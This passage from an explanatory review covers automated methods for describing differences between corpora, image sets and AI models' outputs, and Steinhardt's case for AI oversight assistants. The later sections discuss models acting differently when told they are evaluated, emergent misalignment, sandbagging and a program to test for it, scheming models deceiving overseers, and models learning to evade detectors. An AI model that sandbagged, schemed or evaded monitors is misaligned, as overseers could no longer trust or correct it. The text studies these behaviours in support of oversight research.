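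Subtracting averages fails when a difference changes direction between groups, as with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which is typical of whichever party controls Congress. Xu and colleagues let each feature have a different effect in each group, and this was the only method they tested that could recover these reversed differences. Experts also rated the new methods' hypotheses about real speeches and classroom transcripts as more useful. The researcher still has to know which groups to compare and have the data to define them, so these methods can also give misleading results when a cause is unrecorded.

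### Problems with the wording

Some predicates that seem clear are ambiguous in practice. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a language model could rewrite "mentions people" as "mentions one or more humans" to make clear that a single person counts. Rewriting helps less with "is offensive", because readers disagree about what is offensive. In the 2022 paper, Zhong and colleagues recommend taking the reader's background into account in such cases.

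Claims about a whole corpus cause a more serious error, as with the predicate that named American Airlines' staff. If 30% of each airline's reviews complain about rude staff, the true difference is zero, but V is 0.30. More data would make this false finding look more certain. Zhong and colleagues propose converting every such claim into a predicate that can be applied equally to both corpora, then checking that the result still supports the original claim.

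Some of D5's descriptions also overlap. In one comparison of airline reviews, it described staff as rude and unprofessional, then separately as rude and unhelpful. In a small side experiment with GPT-3, about a third of the valid hypotheses were variations on another one. The total of 3,296 therefore overstates how many different descriptions D5 found. Zhong and colleagues recommend that future measures reward variety, which neither validity nor relevance does.

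Finally, crowdworkers can't reliably judge descriptions that require expert knowledge. A lawyer is needed to judge whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable", and someone with medical training to tell whether an account of drug use describes psychedelics. The authors want experts to judge such findings and help train the verifier. They also acknowledge that, outside machine learning, they were mostly guessing which questions experts would care about. Because they left out descriptions that needed expert knowledge, the 13 findings provide little evidence about how well D5 works in law or medicine.

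### The same procedure on images

Zhong and Steinhardt also worked on a version for pictures, VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). VisDiff first captions 20 images from each set. GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes ten differences, and the program repeats this three times with new images. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, then scores every candidate on all the images. A candidate's final score is the chance that a random image from the first set matches the phrase better than a random image from the second. This is the same idea as CA, with CLIP in place of the human judge.

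VisDiff's top description scored 61% on 50 difficult pairs of image sets, such as sushi with salmon and sushi with tuna. Partly correct answers got half marks. The best of its top five descriptions scored 80%. Without the CLIP ranking, the scores were 54% and 68%.

VisDiff also produced a possible explanation for why models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are less accurate on a second version, ImageNetV2. Other researchers built ImageNetV2 in 2019 by following the original procedure as closely as they could, yet the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. VisDiff's top description of the new set was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues checked when the pictures had been uploaded to Flickr and found that the new ones dated from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly, while the original ones were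 older. The dates support a change in the style of photographs but don't show that it caused the drop in accuracy, which Dunlap and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. Because the pictures came from Flickr, "Instagram" is better understood as a description of their style than of their source.

General-purpose models work much less well on specialist images. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets that radiologists had checked, and its top description scored 2%. Replacing the captioning and ranking models with medical ones raised the score to 29%. Further changes, including repeated rounds of proposals and zooming in on parts of the image, brought it to 47%, though it was 23% on the hardest pairs.

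Even when experts confirm a difference, it may not have caused the outcome. Shen and colleagues compared pneumonia patients who died in hospital with survivors matched by age and sex. The X-rays of those who died showed more tubes and catheters. Radiologists confirmed that this made clinical sense, but the devices mainly reflect how ill the patients already were.

In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to self-driving car data, using much newer models. They cut individual cars, pedestrians and other objects out of street scenes so that each description would concern one kind of object. The top description scored 73% on pictures from the web, but only 56% on driving images that people had labelled. Driving images are often small, dark or blurred, and some of the differences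 were hard even for people to see, such as whether a stationary car had a driver inside.

Modern models can process many images at once, so Truetsch and colleagues also tried skipping the separate ranking step. They gave one model 100 images from each set and had it propose and rank the differences itself. This was faster but less accurate, scoring 64% on the web pictures and 53% on the labelled driving images. When the researchers shuffled the two sets together so that no real difference remained, the model still output the original difference 35% of the time. Scoring each candidate on all the images largely prevents such false findings, even with current models.

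In a practical trial, the researchers compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston and found evidence for all of the top eight descriptions. Five of the eight were about construction work, so repetition remains a problem. Some of the evidence was also indirect. For example, they supported "people wearing t-shirts" by citing the two cities' average temperatures.

Rare differences are the main weakness for this use. Accuracy held steady until about half of the images in each set were unrelated to the difference, then fell quickly. In one of the driving datasets, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances. Self-driving cars have to recognise ambulances, but none of the methods could reliably describe differences that rare.

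## Using descriptions to understand AI models

Language models read and write text, so researchers can study them by choosing a suitable corpus pair. They can compare two models' answers to see how the models differ, or compare the inputs a model gets wrong with those it gets right to see where it fails. They can also study a single neuron by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't.

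Some of the machine learning problems that Zhong and colleagues collected in OPEND5 compare texts written by two language models, and others compare inputs that a model got right with inputs that it got wrong. In a *Community Perspective* profile from AI2050, a fellowship programme that supported him, Steinhardt said that a language model can read AI systems' dialogues in bulk and find patterns that "perhaps shouldn't be there".

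### What users ask and which answers they prefer

Zhong and colleagues applied their 2024 framework, which learns several predicates together, to WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. Developers can't read that many queries, so they may not know how people use their models. The researchers sorted 2,048 opening queries into six clusters and divided the larger clusters again. One resulting group was "requesting graphic design prompts". For the same kind of request, a standard topic model returned the words "ar prompt description detailed", and the researchers had to read the queries to work out that people wanted prompts for an image generator. In a separate run on 1,000 queries, the time series model showed that requests for stories and other creative writing had become more common.

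They also compared Llama-3-70B, an open model that Meta released in April 2024, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The two had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. To look for differences despite the similar ratings, the researchers used the framework to predict, from the user's question alone, whether Llama's answer had won. Llama did better when the question was "open-ended or thought-provoking", and worse when it was technical or contained code.

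The site's maintainers had reached the same conclusion by hand. Both analyses relied on votes from the same site, so their agreement shows that the framework can reproduce a manual analysis but adds little new evidence about the models. The predicates describe only the questions, so they show which kinds of questions Llama won on but not what people liked about its answers.

### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which Steinhardt co-wrote, compares the answers themselves. It explicitly extends the 2022 system, D5 and VisDiff to pairs of texts, each made up of two models' answers to the same prompt. Pairing prevents a false finding that could easily arise with separate corpora, where a model might seem more prone to writing code only because people had asked it more programming questions.

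The researchers use "vibe" to mean a trait that people can recognise, and define it as a scale, for example from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts, five at a time, with answers from the two models being compared, and proposes such scales. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is further along each scale. A judge gives a score of 1 if the first model's answer is further along, −1 if the second's is, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

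VibeCheck drops a trait if the two judges agree little more often than chance would produce, or if its average score is too close to zero. The average score is CA on a different scale:

CA = (1 + average score)/2

The cut-off is 0.05, so a trait can be kept even if it identifies the right model in only 52.5% of pairs, counting ties as half. Such a trait helps little alone, but a logistic regression combines it with the others. GPT-4o then proposes new traits based on pairs that the regression got wrong, usually for three rounds in all. This partly addresses the complaint about the 2022 system that one good description can leave out most of the differences.

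The table shows how well the best traits from each run identified which model wrote an answer and predicted which answer a judge preferred.

| Models and task | Model identified | Preference predicted | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Chatbot Arena | 80% | 61% | Users |
| Command X against TNLG v2, news summaries | 71% | 61% | Language models |
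| GPT-4o against Llama-3-405B, mathematics | 97% | 73% | Language models |
| GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash, image captions | 99% | 89% | Language models |

In the Chatbot Arena data, Llama was friendlier and funnier than its rivals, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. Users tended to prefer answers with these traits. Dunlap and colleagues think this may partly explain why Llama ranked so high on the site despite weaker results on standard benchmarks. But a fixed list of ten common traits, which GPT-4o had written for comparison, predicted users' preferences about as well as the traits VibeCheck found, though it was worse at identifying the model, with 72% accuracy. VibeCheck's traits were therefore more useful for telling the models apart than for explaining users' preferences.

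The mathematics result is weaker than it looks. Dunlap and colleagues used only problems that both models had solved, and found that Llama's answers over-explained each step, which the judges seemed to dislike. The judges preferred GPT-4o's answer 76% of the time, so always guessing GPT-4o would have beaten the 73% in the table if the judges' preferences were split the same way on the test problems. GPT-4o was also one of the two judges, and the researchers acknowledge that language models may favour their own output.

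They also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study, in which 200 annotators identified ten differences between human answers and answers from GPT-3.5. VibeCheck found rough counterparts for eight. One of the two it missed was that GPT may make up facts. The researchers attributed this omission to the proposer, which was itself a GPT model. A proposer that shares the weaknesses of the model it examines may miss the faults an overseer most needs to know about.

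### Comparing features first

VibeCheck needs a language model to read the answers again for every new comparison, which is expensive. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead passes every text once through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which features of a sparse autoencoder become active. This autoencoder was trained on the reader's internal activity on individual tokens (words or parts of words), whereas HypotheSAEs trains its autoencoder on embeddings of whole texts. It has about 65,000 features, most of which already had a short label.

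A text has a feature if the feature is active anywhere in it. The program calculates how much more often each feature occurs in one corpus than in the other. A language model then relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and summarises them in up to ten hypotheses, which a judge model checks against every response. Because the program counts features before any descriptions are written, unlike D5, the search covers all the texts and not just the few that fit in a prompt. The model that reads the texts doesn't have to be the one under study, so the method also works on models whose internals are secret.

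Jiang and colleagues compared xAI's Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. For example, one prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton, but its question was how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no earlier mention of a basket and answered several possible versions of the question.

The two corpora can also come from one model under different conditions. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash programming problems, with and without a message saying that it was being evaluated. With the message, the model's answers showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often. Comparisons like this could help reveal models that behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested.

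Jiang and colleagues tested their method against two baselines adapted from VibeCheck and VisDiff, in which a language model proposes the differences. The baselines cost two to eight times as much, and the differences they proposed were smaller on average. Lisa Dunlap, who led the work on both VibeCheck and VisDiff, is one of Jiang's co-authors.

### A direct comparison of the two approaches

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested an improved version of the language-model approach. Model diffing means finding systematic differences in behaviour between two AI models. In their version, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, a program clusters similar notes, and a language model summarises each cluster as one hypothesis. They also modified Jiang and colleagues' method, mainly by letting the reader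 see the prompt as well as the answer. They ran both methods on 1,000 WildChat prompts and used a judge model to test the results on 500 others.

Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on two separate measures. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour shows up more strongly in one model's answer than in the other's. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, it is the model that the hypothesis named. Jiang and colleagues had used a single difference in frequency, which combines the two:

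difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

For example, both methods found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice encouraged harmful actions. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, which gives a difference of 0.034. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt but named the right model only 51.7% of the time, which is close to guessing, would have the same difference, so the difference alone can't distinguish the two. V has the same problem because it is also a single difference between shares. The 100% accuracy is still uncertain, because it is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts.

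Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often. The hypotheses differed more in wording. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method's hypothesis was that the newer preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The feature method's hypothesis was that it used more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up such tables. The researchers searched the answers directly and found that the share containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. This count is unusually good evidence for a description of a model because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

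Each method also found things that the other missed. Only the language-model method revealed that the model trained on financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The feature method was better at identifying the model's finance-specific behaviors, such as promoting "aggressive" growth strategies.

These results don't directly contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, whose method had its clearest advantage when they compared one model with nine others. Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time, used a stronger language-model baseline, and measured success differently.

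In a third case, neither method found the main change. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 2, taken from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, whose training had led it to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Both methods detected side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but not the assumption. Few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out, and when Kempf and colleagues checked the answers afterwards, they found that none stated it. Better prompts or access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Because a description of a model's outputs can't report what the outputs don't show, the researchers advise against relying on these methods alone for a safety audit.

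### Steinhardt's case for oversight assistants

Steinhardt has since argued for AI systems that do much more than describe differences. In *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk published in September 2026, he proposed training "oversight assistants" to investigate other AI models and report back to people with evidence. He is also chief executive of Transluce, a research lab he co-founded to build such tools.

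Steinhardt starts from the claim that human oversight does not scale. People still do much of the labelling of models' behaviour and testing for faults, sometimes with help from a general chatbot. As models improve, their mistakes become harder for people to spot. He thinks general chatbots will not solve this problem in time, because they would become superhuman overseers only once AI was superhuman in general. A model may also become good at a task before it becomes good at helping people check that task.

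He then argues that many oversight questions are hard to answer but easy to check. For instance, it may take a long search to find a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware, but confirming that the prompt does so is much easier. Zhong and colleagues based their self-training experiment in D5 on the same idea, that validating a discovery is easier than generating one.

If answers are easy to check, developers can train a specialised assistant on huge numbers of questions, using the checks as the training signal. Steinhardt's best example is a system that describes what makes a neuron fire. A language model uses each description to predict the neuron's activity, and the training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate predictions. The resulting system, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4, which was probably far larger. Steinhardt takes this as evidence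 that oversight can improve without waiting for better general AI. He also hopes this approach would let outside groups do good safety work without building frontier models, so they would avoid the conflict of interest in judging their own products.

D5's self-training experiment is a small test of the last two steps. Training on automatic checks helped, but the human scores rose only a fifth as much as the model's own, which shows that an automatic check can be a poor guide to what people would accept. The model had graded its descriptions on the same few texts it had used to write them. Fresh texts and a better judge would probably narrow the gap, and today's models are much better judges than the 2022 model in this experiment.

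The neuron system has a firmer basis because its score depends on measured activity. One reader asked whether its descriptions might still sound good to a language model without being right. Steinhardt replied that the model could raise its score by writing descriptions that suit the predictor, and that this was probably happening to some extent. He added that when the researchers compared its descriptions with human-written ones and checked some by hand, the higher-scoring ones had seemed better.

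### Objections and replies

Some of the most important questions about AI models may be hard to check. A model might cheat on a programming task in a way that fools expert programmers, or quietly do worse work on safety research than it could. Steinhardt hopes that complicated properties will reduce to simpler ones that people or programs can verify. An assistant that understood each part, and how the parts fit together, could then explain reasoning that nobody can check directly. Such a breakdown is least certain to exist in the difficult cases.

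A second concern is that if a detector flags bad behaviour and developers train a model by penalising whatever it flags, the model may learn to avoid the detector instead of the behaviour. The reader who raised this thought that some tools might withstand such training and others might not. Using the tools only for audits would be safer but would make them much less useful. Steinhardt mostly agreed. He questioned whether the usual method of rewarding and penalising answers is the right way to shape models, and suggested studying how training data produces behaviour.

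The same reader pointed out that the argument seems to assume the model under study isn't working against its overseer. Steinhardt replied that a sufficiently powerful overseer should catch a scheming model. He was less worried about the overseer scheming, since it could be much smaller than a frontier system and so less likely to develop strange properties. The reader was not fully persuaded and answered that a model might learn to deceive even an overseer that was superhuman at grading. This remains the hardest objection. The neuron result shows that a small specialist model can describe neurons better than a larger general one, but it didn't test whether the specialist could withstand deception.

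### From the argument to a training plan

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a follow-up published in 2026, proposes writing each oversight question as a short computer program that anyone can run. One example program tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The program generates a set of tasks and gives them to a model twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A second model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts the result as sandbagging.

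Given the program and the result "the gap was above 1.5", the assistant must predict which kinds of tasks were involved. Developers can produce training examples by choosing tasks, running the program and recording the result. The plan calls for about 100,000 programs, many based on experiments in published papers, with about 10,000 inputs each, which would give roughly a billion examples. Later stages would reward the assistant for finding rare behaviours and teach it to turn ordinary questions into programs.

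Transluce argues that this training data can never be wrong because running the program always gives the true output, but that output is true only of what the program measures. The sandbagging program depends on a language model's ratings, which can be wrong about quality just as D5's verifier can be wrong about legroom. A gap of 1.5 points could also have a cause other than sandbagging, such as a model giving shorter and more cautious answers in response to the word "safety". Under the plan, people would see the program and could object that it doesn't measure what they asked about.

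The sandbagging check has much the same structure as D5, though it is not documented as deriving from it. The labelled and unlabelled answers are in effect a pair of corpora, and a system proposes an explanation that a separate step then tests. VibeCheck states that it builds on Zhong's work, while Transluce presents its plan as an extension of probabilistic programming and of its own research on drawing out hidden behaviours.

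The plan sets targets for each scale, starting with models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters that learn one task at a time. At around 100 billion parameters, an assistant trained on many tasks should beat these early specialists without extra training on their tasks. In his September talk, Steinhardt announced initial results from assistants of up to 1.1 trillion parameters, including scaling laws that describe how an assistant's size affects its ability to draw out hidden behaviours. The talk's abstract gives no success rates, so it doesn't show whether the assistants met the plan's targets. Their size also weakens Steinhardt's earlier reassurance that overseers could be much smaller than the systems they monitor.
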